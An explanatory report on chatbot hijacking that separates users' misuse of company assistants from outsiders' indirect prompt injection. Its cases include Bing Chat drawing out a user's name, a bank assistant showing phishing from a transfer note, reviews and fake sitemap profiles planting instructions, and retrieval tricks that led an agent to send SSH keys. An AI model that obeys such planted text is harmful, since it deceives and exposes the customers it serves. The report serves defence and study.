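# Chatbot hijacking: how outsiders take control of a deployed assistant without the user noticing

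## How a website assistant works and whose text it reads

In chatbot hijacking, someone other than the company or the customer takes control of a company's chatbot. This outsider makes the chatbot act for them, in another person's conversation or with another person's authority, without that person knowing. The chatbot is usually an embedded assistant, which a company places in its website or app for visitors and customers. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company or person whose site carries the assistant is called the operator.

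In many hijacking methods, an outsider places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on it. Understanding these methods requires some knowledge of what the model receives when a customer asks a question and who wrote each part.

### Two set-ups, and how common they are

Suppose a visitor to an online water bottle shop opens the chat window and types "Can this one go in the dishwasher?" The visitor's browser sends the question to a server. Who runs that server depends on how the operator built the assistant. Many small operators use a plug-in, which is ready-made software that adds a chatbot to a site with little technical work. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, analyzed 17 of these plug-ins and found two arrangements.

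Some chatbot plug-ins run on the site's own server, alongside the rest of the site. The browser sends the question to that server, and the plug-in passes it to a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, under an account the site's operator pays for. The study's seven plug-ins for WordPress, the leading system for building websites, work this way. With the other ten, the browser sends the question to the plug-in provider, the company that supplies the chatbot software, and that company's servers call the model. The operator pays a subscription and adjusts the assistant from a dashboard.

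The second arrangement breaks down less often, but it passes every conversation through one more company. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites in September 2024, they found 37 visible chatbots that did not work. Of these, 30 used the first arrangement, and in 13 cases the operator's OpenAI quota had run out.

To measure how far the plug-ins had spread, the same researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of them. They found 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in eight months. One plug-in accounted for about 7,600 of the 2025 sites. Most of the sites are small, and only 783 of those found in 2024 ranked among the million most popular. But the operators include local governments, universities and international airports.

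These counts are rough. A trace in a page's code does not prove that a chatbot works, and only 125 of the 200 spot-checked sites had one that answered. The search also left out the larger customer-service platforms, such as Zendesk and Intercom, so it missed some chatbots. No newer count of the same kind seems to have appeared. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of assistants that manipulate customers on the operator's behalf, still gives "more than 10,000 websites" and credits Kaya and colleagues. Website chat is older than language-model chatbots. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* (2022) found one of five chat services on 13,515 of the million top-ranked sites, but those were different products, so the two figures do not show a trend.

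### What the server adds to the question

In either arrangement, the server sends the model more than the dishwasher question. A model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so everything it needs to take into account has to arrive with the question. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". The context is all the text the model receives before it writes an answer. Here it would hold the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far (which the model needs to tell what "this one" refers to), some passages from the shop's pages and perhaps a list of actions the assistant can take. The context has a maximum size, which providers count in tokens (words or pieces of words).

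The system prompt contains the model's standing instructions. A typical one describes the model as a sales agent for the shop, sets its tone and lists topics it should decline to discuss. Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live chatbots that used the most popular plug-in. Of these prompts, 97% instructed the model to turn away questions outside its remit. About three-quarters were slight variations on stock templates, so a weakness in one template is likely to affect many sites.

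The conversation has to be stored somewhere between questions. Some plug-ins keep it on a server, and others leave it with the model provider, which can add it to each new request. Eight of the 17 plug-ins, used on about 8,000 sites, stored the record in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with every question. None of the eight checked whether the record had been altered, which allowed history forging, where someone sends the assistant a false account of what was said.

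Each piece of the context carries a message role, a label that tells the model where the text comes from. OpenAI, in its *Model Spec* (2025), defines five:

- *system*, for messages that OpenAI itself adds;
- *developer*, for the business that builds the application;
- *user*, for the person chatting;
- *assistant*, for the model's own earlier replies;
- *tool*, for the output of other programs.

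OpenAI added the separate developer role. Kaya and colleagues, like most earlier work, put the operator's instructions under "system", which is where the name "system prompt" comes from.

The application assigns these labels, not the model, so a label is only as reliable as the software that attached it. A developer can send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. This has innocent uses. For example, the "Hi! How can I help you?" at the top of a chat window is often a fixed line that the plug-in enters as if the model had written it.

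### Retrieval and tools

A general-purpose model may have no information about this particular bottle, so the plug-in looks the answer up, which is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Ahead of time, a crawler visits the site's pages and keeps only the visible text; many plug-ins repeat the crawl on a schedule. The software cuts the text into overlapping chunks. In a test copy of a bottle shop, Kaya and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens, each sharing 300 with its neighbour. A second model then converts every chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the dishwasher question comes in, the software converts it too, finds the closest chunks and adds them to the context. Some plug-ins skip the search and copy in the whole page the visitor is looking at.

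A crawler that keeps all the visible text also keeps the customer reviews. Fifteen of the 17 plug-ins gathered such user-generated content (text that visitors post on a site) together with the operator's own content, without separating the two. The label they then gave it seems odd to me, as it would to any security engineer.

The tool role exists for outside material of this kind, but only one of the fifteen plug-ins used it. Three entered the retrieved text as user messages, four as assistant messages and seven as system messages. In those seven, a stranger's review could reach the model labeled as if it came from the operator.

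In addition to retrieval, the assistant can use tools, which are functions the model can call, such as an order lookup, a web search or an email. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a request. The context describes each available tool and how to call it. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the model writes a short request that names the lookup function and the order number. The application runs the function, appends the result to the conversation under the tool role and calls the model again. This can repeat several times before the customer sees an answer. Some calls only fetch information, but others, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

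When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only write text. The most popular plug-in introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers counted 144 chatbots that had enabled them. The most common ready-made tools were web search (43 chatbots) and the appointment service Calendly (40), while 42 chatbots had tools that their operators had defined. The researchers could not inspect these custom tools, but leaked descriptions suggested that they included order lookups, database access and password recovery.

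### Who can put text into the context

Five parties can contribute to the model's input. In this report, an outsider is anyone other than the operator, its suppliers acting properly, and the person the assistant is currently meant to serve.

| Party | What it can put into the context | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its own rules, sometimes in messages the operator never sees | System |
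| Plug-in provider | Prompt templates and tool instructions; in the hosted set-up, anything at all, since it assembles the context | Any |
| Operator | The system prompt, product pages, help documents | System or developer for the prompt; varies for the pages |
| User | Questions typed into the chat window | User |
| Outsider | Reviews and comments on the site; web pages or emails that a tool fetches | Tool, if the software follows the providers' design; often something higher |

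The outsider doesn't need an account with any of the other four. A public comment box may be enough if the crawler picks up the comment and the search later selects it.

### Why the labels do not form a wall

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which has largely been solved. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database engine can never treat the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this kind of fix isn't possible for language models. In prompt injection, instructions hidden among other text change what a model does. This works because the model predicts the next token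 from all the tokens in its context, with no internal separation between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

The role labels are part of the same stream of tokens, and models do not reliably follow them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that only the label's effect could be learned. They then put a whole short conversation about gardening under the user label. Despite the label, passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least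 role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Providers can train the model to favour some labels over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme, since adopted by OpenAI and others, that ranks system messages highest, user messages next and tool output last. The model should not simply ignore the lower ranks, because that would make the assistant useless. An operator's car sales bot, for example, should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to, but should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

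Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this distinction with two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained it to ignore every instruction in web search results. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

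Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's newer version of the rule, with the order system, developer, user, tool. Begin with the set of all possible answers, $\mathcal{B}_0$, and take the roles from the top down. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

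Each role can narrow the range of answers that the roles above it allow, and the model disregards a role whose instructions would leave no answer. Taken literally, this formula would make a website assistant follow any instruction in a customer review that doesn't contradict the system prompt, such as one to add a certain link to every answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* prevents this in principle by giving tool output no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some.

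To train GPT-5-Mini to follow the rule, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write lower-ranked messages meant to make it break a higher-ranked instruction, and rewarded GPT-5-Mini when it still followed that instruction. A short program judged each answer, which avoided the errors another model would make as judge. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed roughly one time in eight.

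All of this training relies on the labels being right. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary chat data also unintentionally trains models to follow system messages, since the model does so in most recorded conversations. A model trained this way gives extra weight to any text with a privileged label, including a customer review that a plug-in has filed as a system message.

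## Misuse by the user and seizure by an outsider

Both users and outsiders can exploit a model that does not reliably follow its role labels. A customer might talk a bottle shop's assistant into doing his programming homework. An outsider can act without opening the chat window, by leaving instructions in a product review that enters the model's context when a customer asks a question. News reports often call both hijacking, but the customer with the homework is only misusing a service the shop offered him, while the reviewer has turned the assistant against the customer using it.

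### Four questions

Four questions tell the two situations apart:

- Who supplies the instructions that the assistant follows?
- Who suffers the harm?
- Who knows what is going on?
- Whose authority does the assistant use?

Authority here means what the assistant may do for a particular person, such as reading their orders or changing their email address. In the homework case, the customer writes the instructions himself and knows what he is doing. The shop pays for the computing time, but the assistant does only what it could do for any visitor. In the review case, the instructions come from the reviewer, and the harm falls on a customer who asked an ordinary question and doesn't know anything is wrong. The assistant follows the reviewer's instructions using whatever authority it has to act for that customer.

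The review case is a hijack, meaning that an outsider makes the assistant act for them, in another person's conversation or with another person's authority, without that person knowing.

Harm is not part of the definition, because misuse can hurt bystanders too. A user who gets a shopping assistant to explain where to buy dangerous chemicals may later injure a stranger, but this is still misuse because he used his own conversation. Asking about harm is still useful because it shows who needs protection. A case also isn't a hijack just because the operator doesn't know about it. A shop rarely knows that a visitor is getting free programming help, but the assistant is still serving that visitor.

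### Customers who misuse the assistant

Most of the famous chatbot stories are about misuse. In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based sales assistant to agree with everything the visitor said. The assistant then agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Boing Boing's *It's easy to trick Chevrolet's stupid AI chatbot* (2023) collected other people's attempts on the same assistant. One persuaded it to sell him a Tesla, and another received fan fiction about the racing driver Kimi Räikkönen. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was.

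Those visitors mostly wanted something funny to post, but people who misused Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, got free use of a model that normally costs money, while Amazon paid for the computing. According to Fast Company, Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude and that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to keep conversations on shopping. They claimed they could argue the assistant out of its role or just tell it to stop refusing. In one test by researchers, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. In another, it explained how minors could buy alcohol illegally.

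Stories about getting free coding help from customer service bots also spread on social media, apparently with little truth to them. In March 2026, a viral post appeared to show Pepper, the customer service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing software. Soon afterwards, posts made the same claim about McDonald's and told readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade publication *CIO* that the image was Photoshopped, and that Pepper neither uses generative AI nor can write code. The McDonald's denial is weaker because it comes from an unnamed source, who told *Fast Company* that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit. But the Instagram posts about McDonald's all offered the same image as proof.

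The trick does work on some assistants. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"), describes a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher at the internet company Cloudflare. The assistant on a comics website refused when he openly asked for help with programming. When he attached the request to a question about choosing a comic, it wrote him code to draw a cat in COBOL, an old business programming language. Alonso also showed how to turn such an assistant into a programming interface that other people could send tasks to, and used it for a biscuit recipe and a short science fiction story. The website could then be paying for computing used by any number of strangers. This is still misuse, since nobody else's conversation or account is involved, but it could cost the website far more than one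 visitor getting help with homework.

### The outsider's attack

Researchers described the outsider's attack in February 2023, ten months before the one-dollar Chevrolet incident. At that time, work on malicious prompts still assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by someone else, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email, and the model reads them when another person's request causes it to retrieve that material.

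The researchers tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it read the open page if the user had allowed this. They wrote instructions into the page's HTML comments, which are parts of the code that the browser does not display, so the model received instructions that a user would not see on the page. All the pages were on the researchers' own machines, so no member of the public could come across them.

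In one test, the instructions told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it recommended an "exclusive" website and supplied a link, with an access code that it said it had generated from the name. Following the link could have sent the name to the attacker.

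The researchers had given the model a goal but no script, and it made up the small talk and the access code itself. In a phishing test, the researchers instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won an Amazon gift card, and it added its own sales pressure: "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." In most cases the instructions also stayed in force for the rest of the session, so the assistant could later repeat a question the user had avoided.

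Greshake and colleagues also attacked mock applications they had built on GPT-4. An email assistant that received a malicious message read the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts there, like a computer worm. Another assistant saved part of the attack in its long-term memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which reactivated the attack.

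All of these demonstrations showed only that an attack was possible. The researchers played the victims themselves, described selected sessions and gave no success rates. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked much less well when the planted text was part of a larger program. The demonstrations cannot show how often an attack on a current assistant would succeed, but outsiders can still attempt one wherever an assistant reads text that strangers can write.

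### Jailbreak, injection, direct, indirect

The usual security terms were designed to answer other questions, and specialists disagree about what they mean.

Kaya and colleagues, who studied the website plug-ins, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the number of parties. A jailbreak has two parties, a trusted model provider and an untrusted user who wants to get past the provider's safeguards. A prompt injection has three, because it also involves the application's developer, who is trusted. The untrusted party is then either the user or an outside source of data. This count suits a study of how well plug-ins protect the developer's instructions, but it leaves out the victim of a hijack. When a reviewer plants instructions, the three parties are the provider, the developer and the reviewer, and the innocent customer who asks the question and suffers for it is not counted.

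Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In a March 2024 post, included in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), he complains that people keep using it for jailbreaking. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters built into a model, and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the way an application joins a trusted prompt and untrusted text into one input. He thinks the difference matters because the stakes differ. The most common result of a jailbreak is a "screenshot attack", in which someone makes a model produce something embarrassing and publishes it. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can reach, which may include private data.

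The Chevrolet case shows that Willison's distinction differs from the one between misuse and hijacking. The software combined the visitor's messages with the dealership's instructions, so Boing Boing was right to call it prompt injection by Willison's definition. But it was misuse rather than a hijack. The visitor came away with a screenshot and harmed nobody except the dealership.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a top ten of security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, but OWASP keeps changing its definition. The 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. In the next edition, OWASP (2024) made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, in which the model disregards its safety rules entirely. That edition defines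 a direct injection as a user's input that changes the model's behavior in unintended ways. An indirect injection has the same effect but comes from an external source, such as a website or a file, and either kind can happen by accident.

The third edition came out in August 2026, and Akamai, an internet security company, says it takes a wider view of where injections can enter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection kept first place even though recorded incidents are relatively few.

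Opinion is still divided. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that MITRE ATLAS, another widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff used to do the same, but says on the teaching site Learn Prompting that an online exchange involving Willison and Greshake changed his mind.

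The press uses the terms more loosely. Fast Company uses "hijacking" to mean users getting free work out of company chatbots. Its article also covers Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible after its chatbot made up a refund rule, though nobody had attacked the chatbot. Brejlová treats "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as two names for one kind of manipulation. She discusses the comics website, where a visitor exploits the company, alongside planted instructions that make a company's assistant send out internal data, where an attacker exploits the access of someone inside the company.

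### Where direct and indirect do not fit

"Direct" and "indirect" injection differ in how the attacker's text reaches the model, while misuse and hijacking differ in whose conversation or authority the attacker uses. Misuse is usually carried out by direct injection and hijacking by indirect injection, but either can happen by the other route.

A direct injection can harm someone other than the person typing. The Indian Express (2026) uses the term prompt injection for the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, where the attackers typed the requests themselves and the victims were the account holders. Such an attacker looks like any other user to the software. But an assistant that changes an account's settings should be serving the account's owner, so the attacker is an outsider. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked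 into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. OWASP's leading example of a direct injection, in which an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails, may be another case. If those stores hold other customers' records, the attacker is doing much more than misusing a service.

A user can also want an indirect injection. In a talk in May 2023, Willison showed a website that brought back "Sydney", an unruly persona of Bing Chat that Microsoft had been trying to suppress. The injection was indirect because the instructions were in tiny, disguised text on the page. But the visible text invited visitors to open the Bing sidebar and talk to Sydney, so those who did were misusing Bing Chat themselves, with instructions someone else had written.

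Sometimes there is no attacker. Willison also describes a developer who built a test chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search had found nothing relevant, but this kind of search always returns its closest match, which was a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection, but it was not a hijack, because nobody was trying to make the chatbot act for them.

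### When the user pastes the attacker's text

Greshake and colleagues describe a simpler attack that needs neither a search nor an email. An attacker's website adds instructions to the text a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT as part of a question without noticing the addition. The attacker can also use persuasion, for example by promising an unbelievable answer to anyone who tries a prompt containing instructions in a language they do not understand.

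Here the user delivers the attack, so under OWASP's wording it looks like an unintentional direct injection. The four questions identify it more clearly as a hijack, because an outsider wrote the instructions, the harm falls on the user, the user does not know what the text does, and the assistant acts with the user's authority.

The attacker also benefits when the user pastes in the attacker's text, because it arrives under the user label rather than the tool label. A model that follows its role training correctly will therefore treat the attacker's instructions as the user's own.

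A single message can contain both misuse by the user and a hijack by an outsider. Suppose a post shares a prompt advertised as a way to get discount codes out of a shop's assistant, but it also sends the conversation to whoever wrote the prompt. The person who pastes it is trying to cheat the shop and is unknowingly giving away their own data.

### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions to eight cases. The job application case comes from OWASP's 2023 text, in which an applicant hides instructions in a résumé and the recruiter's assistant then reports that the applicant is excellent. The last column gives the route each case would fall under by OWASP's definitions.

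| Case | Who supplies the instructions | Who suffers | Who knows | Whose authority | Verdict and route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar Chevrolet | The visitor | The dealership | The visitor | No more than any visitor has | Misuse, direct |
| Rufus as a free general assistant | The user | Amazon | The user | No more than any user has | Misuse, direct |
| Website that brings back Sydney | The website's author, with the visitor's consent | Microsoft | The author and the visitor | No more than any user has | Misuse, indirect |
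| Chatbot that became a gerbil | Nobody on purpose | Nobody | Nobody | No more than any user has | Accident, indirect |
| Bing Chat asking for a name (a test) | The page's author | The user | The page's author | The user's | Hijack, indirect |
| Résumé with hidden instructions (a scenario) | The applicant | The employer and the other applicants | The applicant | The recruiter's | Hijack, indirect |
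| Instagram accounts stolen through Meta's assistant | The person typing | The absent account holder | The person typing | The account holder's | Hijack, direct |
| Altered text that a user pastes | An outsider, through the user | The user | The outsider | The user's | Hijack, direct |

### Whether the distinction matters in practice

One could reasonably object that distinguishing misuse from hijacking has little practical use, since both exploit a model's inability to separate instructions from other text. A model without that weakness would resist most of the attacks in the table. Willison acknowledges that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap considerably. Many applications put safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat filters meant to catch injections. People who train models therefore have good reason to work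 on both problems together.

Operators cannot retrain the model, so they usually rely on refusals, terms of use and account bans. All three are based on the assumption that the user is the one misbehaving.

Refusals depend largely on the content of a request. A model can learn to refuse instructions for making napalm no matter who wants them, but a hijacker often asks for something that the rightful user could properly request. Willison imagines a filter that its vendor sells as protection against prompt injection but has trained on jailbreaks. It stops a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a bedtime story from grandmother, but lets through an instruction to find the latest sales figures in someone's email and forward them to a certain address. The wording of that instruction doesn't show whether it came from the mailbox's owner or from a stranger trying to steal the figures.

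Terms of use do not bind someone who plants an instruction in a review and has never opened the chat window. Account bans can even punish the victim. If the instruction makes the assistant do something forbidden, the logs link the action to the innocent customer's account and session, and an automated system would ban that customer.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it followed such a prompt when Greshake and colleagues put it on a web page. A separate filter deleted answers that clearly broke the rules, such as bomb-making instructions, while the model was still writing them, but the planted text continued to influence the model's answers to later questions.

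Bans help somewhat when the attacker types the requests, as in the Instagram thefts, because the suspicious session is the attacker's own. But a ban comes only after the attack, and the account holders needed the assistant to check who was asking before it changed anything.

An operator who keeps customer reviews out of the assistant's context closes one route to a hijack, but visitors can still ask the assistant to write COBOL code at the operator's expense. Pillar Security, which sells security products itself, warns that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without stating whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some combination. An operator who buys such a product may protect the company's computing budget while leaving its customers exposed to hijacking.

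## Instructions planted in content the assistant reads

Suppose the bottle shop lets visitors review its products. A competitor posts a review that starts with a remark about the bottle's lid, then tells any program reading the page to recommend another brand. That night, the plug-in's crawler stores the review with the rest of the page. The next day, a customer asks the assistant whether the bottle leaks. The search finds the chunk containing the review, because the chunk is about that bottle, and adds it to the context. The model follows the instruction and recommends the competitor's brand, which looks to the customer like ordinary advice from the shop.

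Planting an instruction in a review for an assistant to read is a form of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat. The attack fails if the crawler skips reviews, the search picks other passages, or the model ignores the instruction. Researchers have measured how often each step succeeds, mostly in separate experiments.

### A two-cent bank transfer

Attackers can plant instructions in any field that a stranger can fill in and the assistant later reads, not just on a web page. Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their own accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how they turned this assistant into a channel for phishing, where a criminal poses as a trusted organisation to get someone's login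 details.

The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions to the assistant in the transfer's description field. He doesn't need malware, access to the victim's phone, or any contact with the victim. The bank stores the description with the transfer. When the victim later asks the assistant in the bank's app to show recent transactions, it fetches the records, including the attacker's, and passes them to the model. In the demonstration, the model followed the instructions and showed the victim a false request to log in again, which looked like a security check by the bank.

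The customer had asked a routine question and got the reply inside the bank's own app. The assistant could also mention real transactions, which someone sending phishing emails usually knows nothing about. The attacker didn't have to tailor the planted text to a search, because a request for recent transactions returns the latest records regardless of their content. A transfer made that week is very likely to be among them.

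Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed a more careful one. The description that got through lacked the usual phrases telling a model to disregard its instructions, and it read much like other transaction data. It became dangerous only when the assistant put it in the context and wrote an answer from it, which a filter that judges each description separately cannot predict. A filter on the customer's messages would also have missed the attack, because the customer typed nothing suspicious. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that such input filters never see the retrieved documents.

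Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq: giving the model fewer of the fields that strangers can fill in, separating data from instructions, restricting links in the answers and watching for unusual output. They write that they and the bank then confirmed its changes had fixed the problem, but they don't say which remedies it adopted.

This was a controlled demonstration on Bunq's assistant, published by Blue41, which sells software that monitors AI assistants for unusual behavior. A later version of the article no longer names the bank and ends by inviting readers to book a call. Neither version gives the wording of the transfer description or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how reliably the attack worked. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack on the assistant of another, unnamed bank, which also reads what strangers write in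 payment references, although the user's own question in that demonstration repeated some of the instructions.

### How strangers' text gets into the store

On an ordinary website, a crawler usually collects the content the assistant reads. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of 17 plug-ins collect customer reviews, but they used test pages, so they could not tell how many real shops had exposed their assistants in this way.

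The researchers randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plug-in. Planting instructions on real sites would have been unethical, so they looked for signs that the chatbots had read existing reviews. Of the 100 shops, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at these 36 shops questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

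In 13% of the shops, or more than a third of those that displayed reviews, a stranger could get text to the assistant by posting a review. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The method also tends to undercount, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several that refused to talk about specific customers may still have read the reviews. These assistants were exposed but not necessarily hijacked, since the model may still ignore an instruction in a review. Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of the two most popular plug-ins, but neither had acted on it by the time the study came out.

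Besides reviews, crawlers may pick up guest blog posts, community wikis and social media feeds that a site displays. Ahmed and colleagues add support tickets, which some companies feed into the assistant's store of documents. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes two further routes, which De Ceukelaire presented at the hacker conference DEF CON. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that connects businesses with researchers paid to look for security flaws.

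One of these routes is a company's community forum. Many companies let the assistant's crawler index everything on their own domain because they assume they wrote it all. In De Ceukelaire's example, someone comments on a forum post and mentions a promotional code that does not exist. After the next crawl, the assistant gives the code to a customer who asks about discounts and cites the comment as its source. To employees who check the conversation, the cited source looks like any other internal document. A false discount code mostly causes annoyance, but a comment could just as easily give the phone number of a fake support line.

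The other route depends on page names that nobody has reserved. Crawlers fetch certain addresses on every visit, such as the sitemap, which lists the site's pages. Some platforms give each member a profile page whose address is the site's name followed by the username. If the platform has not blocked the username "sitemap", a visitor can register it and take over an address that the crawler always reads. De Ceukelaire did this and put instructions in the profile's biography. The crawler then collected them on every pass as the company's own content, and they took effect when a customer typed a certain phrase. This is more reliable for the attacker than a forum comment, which a crawler might not reach.

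Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how often these methods worked. Companies paid more than $50,000 for all the flaws found in the research, but most of the article is about other kinds of attack.

Instructions are easier to hide in an email than in a public comment, where a moderator may notice them. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain version of its text. The same article shows an email whose formatted version is an ordinary password reset request, while the plain version, which the assistant reads, contains an instruction. The sender can also make text fully transparent, or include an image from a server that sends one picture to people and a different one to AI systems. An employee who approves the assistant's reply may therefore never see the text that influenced it.

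### Getting the search to pick the planted text

A review in the store has no effect until the search selects it. The software compares the lists of numbers that stand for the question $q$ and each chunk $d$. If $E$ is the embedding model, which produces these lists, the usual score is how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

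Only the highest-scoring chunks, often about five, reach the model. An instruction to show customers a login link has little in common with a question about dishwashers, so in a large collection the legitimate chunks will score higher.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, criticise earlier studies for avoiding the problem of getting malicious text retrieved. In some of those studies, the user asked about the latest email, which was the malicious one. Others used a collection that contained only the malicious text. When Chang and colleagues added malicious text to 11 standard collections, on subjects such as news and finance, ordinary questions never retrieved it.

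They then found a cheap way around this by dividing the planted text into a short opening, which serves only to match the question, and the instruction itself. If $a$ is the instruction, the attacker looks for an opening $x$ that maximizes $\mathrm{sim}(q, x \Vert a)$, where $x \Vert a$ is the two texts joined together. Their program generates many random openings, scores them with the embedding model, keeps the best and generates more that resemble those. The attacker needs only a public interface to the embedding model, not knowledge of its internals or access to the rest of the collection. Openings of as few as ten tokens brought retrieval close to 100% across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embedding models, the cost could be as low as $0.21 per target question.

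The researchers also tested the complete attack on a group of cooperating AI agents that handled email. The user asked for a summary of emails on a topic that many genuine messages already covered. In about 80% of trials, a single planted email led GPT-4o to send the attacker the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

The attacker still has to guess what people will ask and which embedding model the site uses. On a small shop's website, he may not need the program or the $0.21. Kaya and colleagues built their test shop from just 35 product pages, so few passages competed for a place in the context. A review also sits on the page of the product it discusses, often in the same chunk as the description. The researchers only had to start their planted comment with the product's name. The plug-ins that copy the whole page into the context don't use a search at all.

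Large shopping sites are harder to attack. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage shopping assistant on Amazon product data. A search finds ten products, a language model reorders them and keeps the top five, and the same model then recommends three. The researchers tried seven published attacks that alter a product's description to get it recommended. Earlier tests had always given the altered description directly to the recommending model.

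When the search had to find the altered description first, about a fifth of the attacks on tenth-placed products failed at that stage. A fixed command telling the model to obey the attacker, which had been the strongest attack in the earlier kind of test, kept the product in the search results only 59% of the time because the added text made the description a poorer match for the customer's query. Three attacks that add strings of tokens calculated from a model's internal workings succeeded less than 2% of the time across the full system. The attacks that held up best used another language model to write and refine persuasive text, and their success rate fell by an average of 13.8%.

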